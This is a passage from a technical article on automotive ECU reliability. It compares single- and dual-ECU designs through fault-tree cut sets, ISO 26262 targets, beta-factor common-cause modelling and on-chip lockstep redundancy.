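The first-order cut sets are the single points of failure named earlier: the voting core and power supply in one design and the link in the other. Their limit of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour comes from ISO 26262, which sorts components into failure-rate classes. The thesis explains that the strictest class limits the failure rate to a hundredth of the ASIL D target, and each further class allows ten times the rate of the one before. Components with better diagnostics may fail more often, up to 10⁻⁷ times per hour if the diagnostics catch at least 99.9% of the relevant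 faults.

A rough estimate shows how much each order matters. Suppose a car is driven for 10,000 hours over its life and every component outside the first-order sets fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each of these components then has a lifetime failure probability of 10⁻⁴. A second-order cut set has probability 10⁻⁸ and a third-order one 10⁻¹², so even 144 third-order sets add almost nothing. Each first-order component contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the single ECU and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for the pair. The pair is slightly more reliable, despite its 67 second-order sets, because it has one fewer component that can cause system failure on its own.

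Julitz and colleagues' own results are similar. With high-quality components, they calculate about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ system failures per hour for one ECU and around 10⁻¹⁰ for two. Both rates are far below the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸, and the researchers conclude that both designs are reliable enough for fault-tolerant operation.

A manufacturer can save more by using less reliable components in the single-ECU design than in the two-ECU design. In the two-ECU design, the study allows third-order components to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour but limits second-order ones to 10⁻⁷. If the second-order components also failed at 10⁻⁶, the 67 pairs would contribute about 7 × 10⁻⁷ system failures per hour over the 10,000-hour life, nearly 70 times the target. At 10⁻⁷ they contribute 7 × 10⁻⁹ and just meet the target. The single ECU has only four such pairs, so far fewer of its components need the lower failure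 rate. Julitz and colleagues therefore conclude that a two-ECU design takes more effort and costs more.

Julitz and colleagues give two different figures for how far the single ECU's component failure rates can be relaxed. They first write that a component rate of 10⁻⁶ brings the system close to 10⁻⁸, then that the third-order and higher-order components can be relaxed to 10⁻⁸. They almost certainly mean 10⁻⁶ in both places, because 10⁻⁸ was their starting value. With components at 10⁻⁶, the 112 third-order cut sets produce 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour over 10,000 hours, which is close to the result they report. They also write that the single ECU has "no single point failures", but this contradicts the two first-order cut sets they list shortly before, which an assessor should rely on instead.

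Comparing 67 cut sets with four makes the cost conclusion look stronger than it is. The study doesn't price any components, and the number of cut sets grows much faster than the number of parts. If each ECU had eight components that could each disable it alone, they would form 8 × 8 = 64 fatal pairs, and a 2oo3 set of sensors would add three more, for a total of 67. Julitz and colleagues print only an excerpt of the tree, so their 67 may have a different breakdown. But the example shows that a manufacturer might have to improve only about sixteen parts, some of them identical in both ECUs. The extra housing, wiring and connectors could easily cost more than those improvements.

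### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that every processor has the same failure rate. A designer who wants diversity might replace one of three identical MCUs with a different, less mature one that fails ten times as often. The 2oo3 failure probability for a ten-hour drive would then rise by a factor of seven, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. The independent-failure model shows only this loss of reliability because it leaves out the defects that diversity guards against.

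The failure rates are mostly placeholders. Julitz and colleagues use 10⁻⁴ per hour for an MCU in one study and 10⁻⁸ in the next, and Drago and colleagues use 10⁻⁵ for a complete driving channel. At 10⁻⁸, the failure rate of a single MCU without redundancy would equal the overall ASIL D target but miss the stricter limit for a component that can fail alone. Julitz and colleagues point out that changing all rates by the same factor only stretches or shrinks the curves in time, so their comparisons are more trustworthy than their absolute numbers.

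Leaving out repair may make every arrangement look less reliable than it is. Many faults are temporary, such as a flipped bit that disappears after a restart. If restarts cleared every fault within a minute on average, the 2oo3 failure probability over ten hours would fall from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸. Julitz and colleagues suggest adding a repair rate to the dual fail-safe model, so that ECU 1 can correct its errors while ECU 2 drives. No published version of their comparison includes a repair rate, and adding one might well improve the two-ECU result considerably.

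Reconfiguration also changes the failure probability, sometimes in an unexpected direction. Butler and Johnson describe a system of three computers that responds to the first failure by removing the faulty computer and one of the healthy ones. With quick fault detection, this halves the ten-hour failure probability to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, because the system then needs only one computer to survive, whereas the ordinary 2oo3 vote needs both remaining computers. However, the last computer then drives without a second one to check its output.

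The most serious omission is failures that disable several components at once. If water floods the housing of a single ECU, all four working MCUs fail together, and the Markov model would need a transition from (4, 3) to (0, 3). It has no such transition because Julitz and colleagues allow only one component to fail at a time. They write in their abstract that single-ECU systems are more reliable and that multi-ECU systems are more robust against common-cause and cascading failures, but their model supports only the first claim. The second relies on the greater scope for diversity between ECUs, which is a reasonable argument, but they did not calculate how large the benefit is.

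Later readers can easily miss this. Drago and colleagues, whose own model includes common-cause failures, describe the 2022 study as showing reliability "under assumptions of independent and common-cause component failures". In the 2023 paper, Julitz and colleagues themselves praise Markov models for capturing cascades, in which one failure triggers others. Markov models can do that, but every transition in the paper's matrix removes exactly one component, at a rate that doesn't depend on which other components have already failed.

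Even a rare shared failure would change the comparison. If an event that disables the whole ECU occurs 10⁻⁸ times per hour, it adds 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability of a ten-hour drive. That is 25 times the 4 × 10⁻⁹ calculated for four independent processors with a 2oo4 vote.

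## Finding common causes and adding them to the calculation

A flooded housing, a failed voltage regulator or a bad software update can stop several processors that the reliability model treats as independent. Engineers look for such causes in a dependent failure analysis, remove the ones they can, and estimate how often the rest will occur. The search can be quite thorough, but the estimate is much less certain because there is little public data on how often redundant vehicle computers fail together. A designer can still compare one ECU with two, since the choice often depends only on whether the second ECU removes a small fraction of the shared failures.

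### Searching for shared causes

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) contains the requirements for the analysis, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 11* (2018) adds guidance for semiconductors, with a workflow and examples. In practice the work comes down to four steps:

1. Pick the elements that have to fail independently of each other.
2. List the initiators, which are the events or defects that could start a dependent failure, and the coupling factors that let each one reach several elements.
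3. Choose a measure against each.
4. Verify that the measure works.

ISO has marked Part 9 for revision, so the details may change.

The search for common causes can start with the cut sets of a fault tree, because multiplying the failure probabilities in a cut set assumes that its components fail independently. The two-ECU tree of Julitz and colleagues has 67 cut sets of two components each. If most of them combine a part of one ECU with a part of the other, the analyst can cover those together by asking what could disable both ECUs. For a single ECU with a 2oo4 vote, the question is what could disable three of the four MCUs. The analyst also has to include parts that monitor other parts. If a watchdog shares a power supply with its processor, for example, a failure of that supply stops both at once.

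*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), a study of safety equipment in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it. If one technician calibrates every level sensor on a tank using a faulty method, the mistake in the method is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. In a car, a voltage spike could be the root cause and a shared supply line the coupling factor. The line carries the spike to both ECUs but does no harm by itself.

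A surge protector would remove the root cause, and a second supply line would remove the coupling. The second supply line is usually the better measure because it also protects against causes nobody listed, such as a corroded fuse or a mechanic unplugging the wrong cable.

Two failures from the same cause count as a common-cause failure only if they fall within a critical period. Hauge and colleagues give the length of a flight as an example. For a car, this period is the time it spends driving on one channel, so it depends on what the car does after the first failure. Suppose vibration cracks a solder joint in ECU 1 in March and the same joint in ECU 2 in April. The car loses both units only if ECU 1 has not been repaired by the time ECU 2 fails.

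### Ten causes in the two designs

The table applies the procedure to the two reference designs. The measures are examples, and a real analysis would list several for each cause.

| Cause | What one ECU shares | What two ECUs may still share | Example of a measure, and a way to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Board and power connector | Battery and voltage converter | Second supply with a cut-off switch; short-circuit one supply and measure the other |
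| Clock | Possibly one oscillator | Network time | Watchdog with its own oscillator; shift the main clock and see whether the watchdog reacts |
| Temperature | Cooling path | Coolant loop | Early stop when a sensor reads too hot; switch off the coolant pump in a climate chamber |
| Vibration | Board and mountings | The same road | Different mounting points; shake both until parts break |
| Water | Housing seal | The same recess in the floor | One box mounted higher; spray and immersion tests |
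| Electromagnetic interference | Board and wiring | Cables that run side by side | Separate cable routes; expose both ECUs to strong radio signals |
| Sensors | All sensor data | All sensor data | Different sensor types for the backup; feed in corrupted data |
| Software | Identical code | Identical code | Separately written code; run both versions on the same difficult cases |
| Updates | One download | One download | Update one ECU at a time; interrupt an update on purpose |
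| Production defects | Part batches and soldering run | Part batches and factory | Different suppliers or batches; compare the batch numbers |

The second ECU helps most against heat, vibration, water and interference, because these act locally and the designer can mount the ECUs apart. Bad sensor data and software errors affect both ECUs however far apart they are.

Failure data from US nuclear plants suggest that the physical causes deserve this attention. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted these failures by cause in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. In their baseline estimates, environmental causes such as heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference were two to three times as likely as the average cause to disable several redundant components at once. Design, manufacturing and installation errors, grouped as one cause, were 40–80% more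 likely than average to do so.

A fault in a shared clock is dangerous because every processor can keep running and make the same error. Suppose all the MCUs in one ECU use the same oscillator, and it runs 5% slow. Each MCU counts the wheel pulses over too long an interval and calculates a speed about 5% too high. Because the results agree, the vote doesn't detect the error.

A measure against common-cause failures can itself add a shared part. This can happen in the power supply. The dual fail-safe design has a separate supply for each ECU, but both supplies may charge from the same converter. A switch between the supplies can isolate a short circuit. If the switch sticks closed, however, a short in one supply still brings down both ECUs, so the switch also has to go on the list of common causes.

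Updates could follow a precedent from the process industry. A checklist in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) covers whether technicians stagger maintenance on redundant channels and let the diagnostic tests run in between. Similarly, a car could update ECU 1, drive with it for a week and then update ECU 2. This would protect the car from a faulty installation but not from an error that takes months to appear, and the two ECUs would have to work together for a week while running different software.

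Going through such a list by hand is laborious in a premium car, which can have up to 100 control units according to *Model-based Development of Safety-critical Functions and ISO 26262 Work Products* (Sari and Reuss, 2017). Sari and Reuss instead describe the vehicle in a computer model that records each function, the hardware it runs on and the safety goal it serves. A program generates an error model from this description, engineers add how each part can fail, and a separate tool derives the fault trees. Sari's book *Fail-operational Safety Architecture for ADAS/AD Systems* (2020), the source of both reference designs, adds an automated dependent failure analysis.

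This kind of model is most useful when the design changes. If an engineer moves a monitoring function onto the processor it monitors, a search of the model can show that two supposedly independent functions now share hardware. But the search finds only what somebody has entered, so a model of functions and chips will miss a coolant hose that runs above both ECUs.

### The beta factor

Some shared causes remain after all the measures. The simplest way to include them in the calculation is the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. It splits the failure rate in two:

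$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

If an MCU fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour and β is 2%, the MCU and all its partners fail together 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. This rate is twice the ASIL D target, and in this model adding more MCUs would not reduce it.

If engineers can identify the shared part, they should give it its own entry in the fault tree. Hauge and colleagues describe a plant where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. Investigators traced what had looked like a typical common-cause failure to one hydraulic unit that powered all the valves and had probably been left with air in its lines after an overhaul. Hauge and colleagues would ideally model that unit as a separate source of failure. In a car, the same applies to a shared connector or voltage converter. The beta factor then covers only the causes that nobody can list individually, which avoids counting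 the same failure twice.

Separate entries also keep the choice of chip from changing the calculated rate of flooded housings. If β covers flooding, buying chips with half the failure rate also halves the calculated flooding rate, because β multiplies the processor's failure rate, even though the chips don't affect whether water gets in.

### When two ECUs beat one

The beta factor makes it possible to repeat the earlier comparison of a single ECU with a 2oo4 vote and a dual fail-safe pair. Let q be the probability that one processor fails during a drive. In the single ECU, a fraction β of processor failures disables all four processors. In the pair, a smaller fraction β₂ disables both ECUs. The failure probabilities are then roughly

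$$P_{\text{one ECU}} \approx 4q^3 + \beta q$$

$$P_{\text{two ECUs}} \approx 4q^2 + \beta_2 q$$

The first term in each line is the independent part from the earlier formulas. For small q, the term 4q³ hardly matters, so the pair is more reliable when

$$\beta - \beta_2 > 4q$$

At q = 0.001, the second ECU has to remove shared causes that account for at least 0.4% of processor failures. The values of β and β₂ in the table are illustrative.

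| q | β | β₂ | One ECU fails | Two ECUs fail | More reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Two ECUs |
| 10⁻³ | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | One ECU |
| 10⁻³ | 1% | 0.8% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | One ECU |
| 10⁻² | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | One ECU |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | Two ECUs |

One ECU is better in three of these cases. With β at 0.3%, its designers have already removed most of the shared causes. With β₂ at 0.8%, the second ECU runs the same software and uses the same supply as the first, so separating them helps little. At q = 10⁻², the processors are so unreliable that independent failures dominate, and the 2oo4 vote handles those better.

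A production car should be closest to the last row, which assumes a processor failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a ten-hour drive. The single ECU then fails at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, just at the ASIL D target, and the pair at 10⁻⁹. Without common causes, the single ECU's calculated failure probability for the whole drive would be 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ instead of 10⁻⁷, or 25 million times lower. As processors become more reliable, independent failures decline so quickly that common causes account for almost all of the calculated failure probability.

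The single ECU also benefits here from its better voting rule. Four single-processor ECUs with a 2oo4 vote would fail with probability 4q³ + β₂q if the network and voter were perfect. In the first row of the table that comes to 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the single ECU's failure probability and a fifth of the dual fail-safe pair's. With equal voting rules, separate ECUs are less likely to fail than a single ECU whenever β₂ is smaller than β, not counting failures of the extra communication.

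Common causes also reduce the value of extra processors inside the box. When failures were independent and q = 0.001, a fourth processor made the system almost a thousand times more reliable. With β at 1%, a 2oo3 vote fails with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and a 2oo4 vote with probability 10⁻⁵, so the fourth processor prevents less than a quarter of the failures.

### Estimating beta with a checklist

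IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard from which ISO derived ISO 26262, includes a method for estimating β before failure data are available. According to IEC (2010), the method covers hardware-related common-cause failures, so it leaves out shared software errors. It also has special rules for redundancy on a single chip.

The assessor answers 37 questions on eight kinds of defence, including separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. Typical questions are whether the channels are on separate circuit boards and whether their signal cables are separate at every point. Each answer earns points, which depend partly on the diagnostic tests, and the total determines β. For logic units such as computers, β ranges from 0.5% to 5%.

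Rao and colleagues explain that the method uses one factor, β, for dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss and another, β_D, for those they detect. The rate of common-cause failures is

$$\lambda_{CC} = \lambda_{DU}\,\beta + \lambda_{DD}\,\beta_D$$

where λ_DU is the rate of undetected and λ_DD the rate of detected dangerous failures. Take an MCU with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, of which the diagnostics detect 90%, and let β be 2% and β_D 1%. The result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The factor for detected failures can be lower because a shared cause such as rising heat may not strike every processor at once, so a quick diagnosis of the first failure leaves time to react.

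The points are hard to check. Rao and colleagues found no information on how the standard's points were chosen. They propose 33 more questions, mostly on human factors and programmable controllers, and base the upper limit for β on a company's safety culture, with 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor. The two methods could therefore give very different values of β for the same ECU.

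A related checklist shows how much the weights matter for the choice of packaging. In *Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, an appendix to the handbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, channels on separate circuit boards earn up to 140 points across two columns. Separate racks earn 150, and separate rooms or buildings 160. Having one electronic and one mechanical channel earns up to another 125 points. A single ECU with a circuit board for each channel would therefore get most of the credit for separation. That may be reasonable in a dry control room. In a car, the housing keeps out water and road salt, so a second housing is probably worth more than the ten extra points given for separate racks.

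ISO 26262 doesn't appear to require a value of β. Its ASIL D target of 10 FIT covers random hardware failures, and it deals with dependent failures in a separate analysis. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a guide to the standard, notes that the analysis of systematic failures does not consider their probability. Many common causes are systematic, such as a badly placed coolant hose or a software error. A manufacturer could therefore report a hardware failure rate far below 10 FIT while addressing the most likely cause of a total failure only in a written argument.

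It is difficult to argue that subsystems are sufficiently independent. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) reports that a working group from industry and academia named such independence as a key challenge for automated driving. The group's next task was to find strategies for arguing that subsystems have it.

### What the measurements show

Most of the measured values come from industrial plants. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. The nuclear figures come from *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) and *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), which cites an earlier review by Brookhaven National Laboratory.

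| Equipment | Result | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas shutdown valves | 12% | β |
| Oil and gas pressure, level, temperature and flow sensors | 15% | β |
| Oil and gas fire dampers | 20% | β |
| Redundant pairs in US nuclear plants | 2% | Share of failure events in which both fail |
| Digital control equipment in US nuclear plants | 18 of 97 | Events with a possible or confirmed common cause |

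The oil and gas values were two to four times the 5–7% assumed in the industry's previous handbook. Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions for redundant equipment may have been too optimistic.

The nuclear figure of 2% is a share of failure events, whereas a beta factor is a share of component failures. An event in which both components fail involves two component failures, so the corresponding β is about 4%. Older data gave an estimate twice as high. A beta factor thus depends on how an industry builds and maintains its equipment, and it can change a good deal in a decade.

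The nuclear data also contradict the simple beta model's assumption that a shared cause disables either one processor or all of them. In groups of four, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that exactly three components fail together more often than all four (0.44% of events against 0.25%). A 2oo4 vote fails in both cases. With these shares and q = 0.001, a 2oo4 vote would fail with probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ and a 2oo3 vote with probability 6 × 10⁻⁵. The fourth processor therefore reduces the failure probability by more than the simple model predicts, but by far less than a factor of a thousand.

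None of these values transfers directly to a vehicle computer. Hauge and colleagues left out logic units, the closest equivalent, because the plants did not label them well enough to trace their failures. Annual tests revealed most of the failures they counted, whereas a car can test its processors before every drive. Nobody recalibrates a car's ECUs by hand, which removes some human error. However, plant control computers don't undergo years of vibration or all receive new software overnight, as a car's do.

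Individual values also differ widely from the averages. Some of the six installations had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, and others had far more than expected. Ma and colleagues found that baseline values for water strainers in nuclear plants were two to three times the general average, while those for pumps were 40–70% below it. Liu and colleagues warn that data from other industries need qualification before use even in nuclear plants, and applying plant data to cars is a larger step.

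Still, the data are good enough for a rough decision. Suppose β for a single vehicle ECU is 4%, as in the nuclear pairs. At q = 0.001, adding a second ECU is worthwhile if it brings β₂ below 3.6%, which means removing a tenth of the shared failures. Two ECUs in different parts of the car, with separate supplies and cables, could plausibly do that. If β is 0.5%, the second ECU must remove four-fifths of the shared failures, which is unlikely when both run the same software.

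Nobody seems to have published a measurement of β₂ for vehicles. The nuclear industry has a similar gap in its data on neighbouring reactors at one site. Its data cover redundant equipment within a single reactor unit, and Ma and colleagues report concern that applying those values to two units would overstate how often their equipment fails together. Idaho National Laboratory plans a study to measure this.

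### Why testing can't settle the question

A manufacturer might hope to skip the estimate and simply test the finished system. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the test must be so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

$$T = \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-8}} \approx 3 \times 10^8 \text{ failure-free hours}$$

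A hundred test cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to complete the required hours. A million customers' cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would need nine months, but they would be on the road before the proof existed. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, and a major software change may mean starting again.

Testing the parts separately takes much less time than testing the complete system, but the results can only be combined this way if the parts fail independently. Werling and colleagues give the example of a camera, a lidar and a radar that trigger the brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the probability that the system misses a pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this by testing the complete system would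 take about 100,000 encounters, a hundred times as many.

The calculated probability depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. If no two sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, the data show with 95% confidence only that joint misses occur in fewer than 0.3% of encounters, a limit about 270 times the calculated probability. Fog that blinds the camera and lidar together once in 5,000 encounters would probably not appear in the sample, yet it would make the vote fail about 18 times as often as calculated, before counting the independent misses. Werling and colleagues present the calculation as a first step and treat dependence between sensors separately.

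Tests are more useful when they target a particular cause. If engineers spray both ECUs with water and it gets into only one, they have good evidence that the seals and mounting positions work, though the test doesn't show how often a car will drive through deep water.

Manufacturers could also measure the beta factor in their own fleets. To show with 95% confidence that β₂ is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 processor failures, none of which disabled both ECUs. A million cars, each with four processors that fail 10⁻⁶ times per hour, would produce that many failures in about two years. But someone would have to find out why each processor failed. Liu and colleagues looked at 489 hardware-related failures of digital equipment in nuclear plants, and the cause of 433 was unknown.

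## Faults shared by processors on one chip, and measures against them

Two cores on one chip are millimetres apart in the same piece of silicon, and they usually receive power and a clock signal through the same pins. How dangerous a shared fault is depends on the second core's purpose. If the second core only has to expose errors so that the chip can stop, a shared fault is dangerous when both cores produce the same wrong result. If the chip has to keep driving the car, a shared fault is dangerous whenever it stops both cores, even if the chip detects it immediately. This is much of the reason some engineers rate redundancy on one chip highly and others won't rely on it.

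### Why Kopetz treats a chip as one unit

*The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) argues for separate chips in cars and aircraft that have no mechanical link between the driver or pilot and the controls. In its example, such a system may fail at a rate of no more than 1 FIT (one failure per billion hours), although each of its components fails at 1,000 FIT.

Since testing can't confirm such a low rate, designers have to rely on a calculation that assumes independent fault-containment units. Kopetz therefore puts everything that a single fault can affect into the same unit. By his list, two processors on one die share:

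- their location, so a crack or a drop of water can reach both
- the production process and the masks, which are the templates for printing the circuits, so a misaligned mask can weaken both
- the bulk silicon, through which heat and stray currents spread
- the power supply and earth
- the timing source

A designer can remove some of these dependencies, for example by adding a second oscillator, but two circuits on one die always share their location and silicon. To survive local damage, the car therefore needs a second chip in a different location. Kopetz concludes that engineers must treat an SoC as a single unit that can fail in any way, including by sending wrong but plausible commands.

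An error detector on the same die as the processor it checks can fail along with it. Kopetz supports this with fault-injection experiments, in which researchers deliberately disturbed computers on a network and counted how many of the failed ones fell silent and how many sent messages at the wrong time. Without a detector, there were about 50 silent failures for every mistimed transmission. A guardian circuit at each computer raised the ratio to about 1,000 to one, and with an independent guardian at the centre of the network, the researchers observed no mistimed transmissions. The guardians checked only timing, however, so a message sent on time with a wrong steering angle could still have got through.

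The number of chips a system needs also depends on how they can fail. According to Kopetz, surviving k failures takes k + 1 chips if a failed chip always falls silent, 2k + 1 if it may send wrong values but stays synchronised with the others, and 3k + 1 if it can behave in any way. Surviving a single failure therefore takes two, three or four chips, so a designer who can ensure that a failed chip always falls silent saves one or two.

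### What integration gains

Most chip failures are temporary, such as flipped bits that a restart clears. Kopetz gives rough upper limits for the failure rates of an SoC. The last column applies them to a fleet of one million cars, each driven 400 hours a year.

| Failure | Upper limit | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, and the chip falls silent | 1,000,000 FIT | 400,000 |
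| Temporary, and the chip sends wrong output | 10,000 FIT | 4,000 |
| Permanent | 100 FIT | 40 |

The ASIL D target corresponds to about four failures a year in the same fleet. Engineers call the failures in the second row silent data corruption when the chip gives no sign that its results are wrong. The limits are more than twenty years old, and Kopetz expected temporary failures to become more common. *Fault Injection Analysis of Automotive Benchmarks using HPC-Based Monitoring* (Montemurro, 2025) still describes bit flips caused by radiation as a key threat, because smaller transistors are more sensitive to radiation.

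These temporary errors are the main reason to put redundant cores on one chip. Baleani, Ferrari and colleagues (2003), in *Fault-Tolerant Platforms for Automotive Safety-Critical Applications*, agree with Kopetz that designers cannot divide a chip into independent units. If the risk of a cracked package or damaged silicon is too high, they see no solution except a second chip placed at a distance. They still recommend redundancy within the chip. A car with two unprotected chips would have to switch from one to the other whenever a flipped bit stopped a processor, and at Kopetz's upper limit this would happen to each car about once every two and a half years.

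Cores on one die can also check each other much faster than cores on separate chips can. In his dissertation, *Interface Design in the Time-Triggered System-on-Chip Architecture*, El Salloum (2007) compares a three-way vote inside one chip with a vote across three chips. Networks inside a chip could carry over 100 gigabytes per second, with delays as short as several clock cycles. Networks linking chips carried 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second, with much longer delays. Car networks are faster today, but cores on one die can still compare every result before it leaves the chip, whereas two ECUs can compare only what they send each other.

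Putting processors on one chip also removes parts that can break. A signal between two chips passes through solder joints and board tracks, and a signal between two ECUs also passes through connectors, where vibration or corrosion can interrupt it. The designer of a single die can decide where each core sits, how long its wires are and which supply line feeds it, while a carmaker that buys two finished processors cannot change any of these.

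Kottke and Steininger (2004) report in *A Generic Dual Core Architecture with Error Containment* that an earlier design with the two processors on separate chips had proved too expensive because of the board space and assembly. Baleani and colleagues estimated the silicon area of several single-chip arrangements in multiples of one core's area.

| Arrangement | Smaller system | Larger system | After one core fails |
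|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 11.5 | 52.5 | Wrong output is possible |
| Lockstep pair | 14.5 | 64.8 | The pair stops |
| Three cores in lockstep with a vote | 15.8 | 65.8 | The other two continue as a pair |
| Two lockstep pairs | 17.4 | 67.4 | The other pair continues |
| Two cores that run separately and exchange results | 27.4 | 127.3 | One continues if a self-test finds the faulty core |

In the larger system, a lockstep pair takes 23% more area than a single core, mostly because the memory needs extra bits for error correction. Going from two cores to four, arranged as two lockstep pairs, adds another 4%. Baleani and colleagues preferred this design because the pairs can back each other up or run different programs at twice the total speed.

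These estimates depend on small cores and a large memory; the memory occupied up to 94% of the area. A current driving SoC also contains large accelerators for neural networks, and a second or third copy of these would add far more than a few per cent to the chip's area.

### When both cores make the same mistake

A brief dip in the supply voltage can cause the same error in two identical cores, which a comparator cannot detect because their outputs still match. Lower voltage slows the transistors, and the signal on each core's slowest path may then arrive after the clock tick that should have captured it. Identical cores have the same slowest path, so both may store the same wrong value.

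In *Power supply induced common cause faults*, Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009) briefly interrupted the power supply shared by two cores to investigate how likely common-cause faults are. They tested three dual-core designs, one on a programmable chip and two on commercial chips, and found that unprotected pairs were vulnerable. As countermeasures, they tried parity bits, voltage monitoring and a time delay between the cores. The delay was particularly effective, and so was voltage monitoring combined with wider timing margins. With a wider margin, the chip runs more slowly than it could, which gives the monitor time to react before the calculations go wrong.

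Tummeltshammer and Steininger (2009), in *On the Risk of Fault Coupling over the Chip Substrate*, described step by step how a common-cause fault develops when a disturbance spreads through the silicon. Their experiments showed that the disturbance must affect both cores at almost the same place and time to cause matching errors. They therefore concluded that heat and mechanical stress pose little risk, because they travel slowly. For example, if a hot spot reaches the second core a microsecond after the first, a comparator checking cores that run at 200 MHz has already had 200 clock cycles in which to detect a difference.

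Steininger and Tummeltshammer (2011), in *Replicated processors on a single die*, report that even small asymmetries between the cores drastically reduce the probability of a common-cause fault. This is relevant to *Analysis of common cause faults in dual core architectures* (Tummeltshammer, 2009), which examines the very high common-cause rates that safety standards predict for single chips. Those rates may well be too pessimistic for undetected errors if the cores are compared at every clock cycle.

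This contradicts Kopetz less than it seems to. If the power supply fails and both cores stop without sending anything wrong, the comparison has worked as intended, but a driverless car with no other computer can no longer steer.

### Measures on the chip

Designers can combine several measures, each against a different kind of shared fault.

| Measure | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
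| Delayed lockstep | Errors in one core, and most brief disturbances of both | Shared design errors; loss of output after a mismatch |
| Three cores with a vote, or two lockstep pairs | Loss of output when one core fails | Failure of a shared clock, supply or memory |
| Separate clocks and power domains | Failure of one on-chip clock or regulator | Failure of the external supply or earth |
| Physical spacing | A particle strike or hot spot in one place | Damage to the whole die or package |
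| Memory and interconnect partitioning | One program overwriting another's data | Physical failure of the shared memory or interconnect |
| On-chip safety controller | A main processor that hangs or overheats | Faults that also disable the controller |
| Redundant work on different parts of a graphics processor | A defect in one of those parts | Failure of the shared scheduler, memory or supply |

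In Kottke and Steininger's design for delayed lockstep, the second core runs one and a half clock cycles behind the first. If a voltage dip hits while the first core is adding up the steering angle, the second core hasn't reached that addition yet, so the dip disturbs a different step and the results no longer match. The delay helps less if the cores share a design error that makes them multiply two particular numbers incorrectly, because both cores then make the same mistake.

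The delay also means that the first core could send out a wrong value before the second has checked it. Kottke and Steininger therefore added a circuit that holds back each write for two clock cycles. In simulation, they injected more than 114,000 faults without this circuit and more than 117,000 with it. In both tests, the pair detected every fault that had any effect. Without the circuit, 14% of the faults caused a wrong write before detection, and with it none did. Each fault affected a single point in the design, so the results show how well the pair catches errors in one core. The later experiments with supply interruptions are better evidence for disturbances that reach both cores.

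The route of the clock wire affects whether a break in it is detected. If the clock stops for the second core and for the delay circuit in front of the comparator, both inputs to the comparator freeze. They may go on matching while the first core sends out wrong values, and a watchdog connected to the first core would not detect the fault. Kottke and Steininger solve this by running the clock wire to the second core first and then to the first core, which has to keep triggering a watchdog that has its own time source. A break before the second core then stops both cores, and the watchdog reacts.

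After a mismatch, a lockstep pair needs help to resume work. EEJournal (2017) lists three options for a dual-core design from the chip-design company Synopsys: reset the core, interrupt it, or notify another processor. The pair must also save its state regularly so that it can return to a correct one, which brings the total cost to more than twice that of an unprotected processor (Barbirotta, 2024). With a third core, the chip can continue without returning to a saved state. In El Salloum's design, a restarted core waits for the next scheduled exchange and copies the state on which the three cores have voted. If the same core keeps failing, a spare can replace it.

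Separate clocks make lockstep harder because two independent oscillators drift apart, so the comparator can no longer compare the cores cycle by cycle. The cores then have to exchange finished results instead. The last row of the area table shows such a design, in which the duplicated memory almost doubles the silicon area. Separate power domains are easier to combine with lockstep. Analog Devices recommends a separate supply or clock for the redundant part where possible, and otherwise a monitor that detects when the shared voltage is too high or too low.

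Partitioning protects against cascading failures. For example, if a faulty parking program tries to write into the steering program's memory, an access protection unit in the chip's interconnect can block it. Dörr (2024) found in *Pattern-Based Logical Isolation for Safety-Critical Multicore Systems* that engineers often struggle to configure these units correctly, especially across several connected chips. Dörr's software generates the settings from a model of the system and shows the routes by which failures could still spread. El Salloum also gives each core fixed time slots on the on-chip network, so a core that sends too much can't delay the others. The network remains a single point of failure, and El Salloum assumes that it won't fail while the system is in use.

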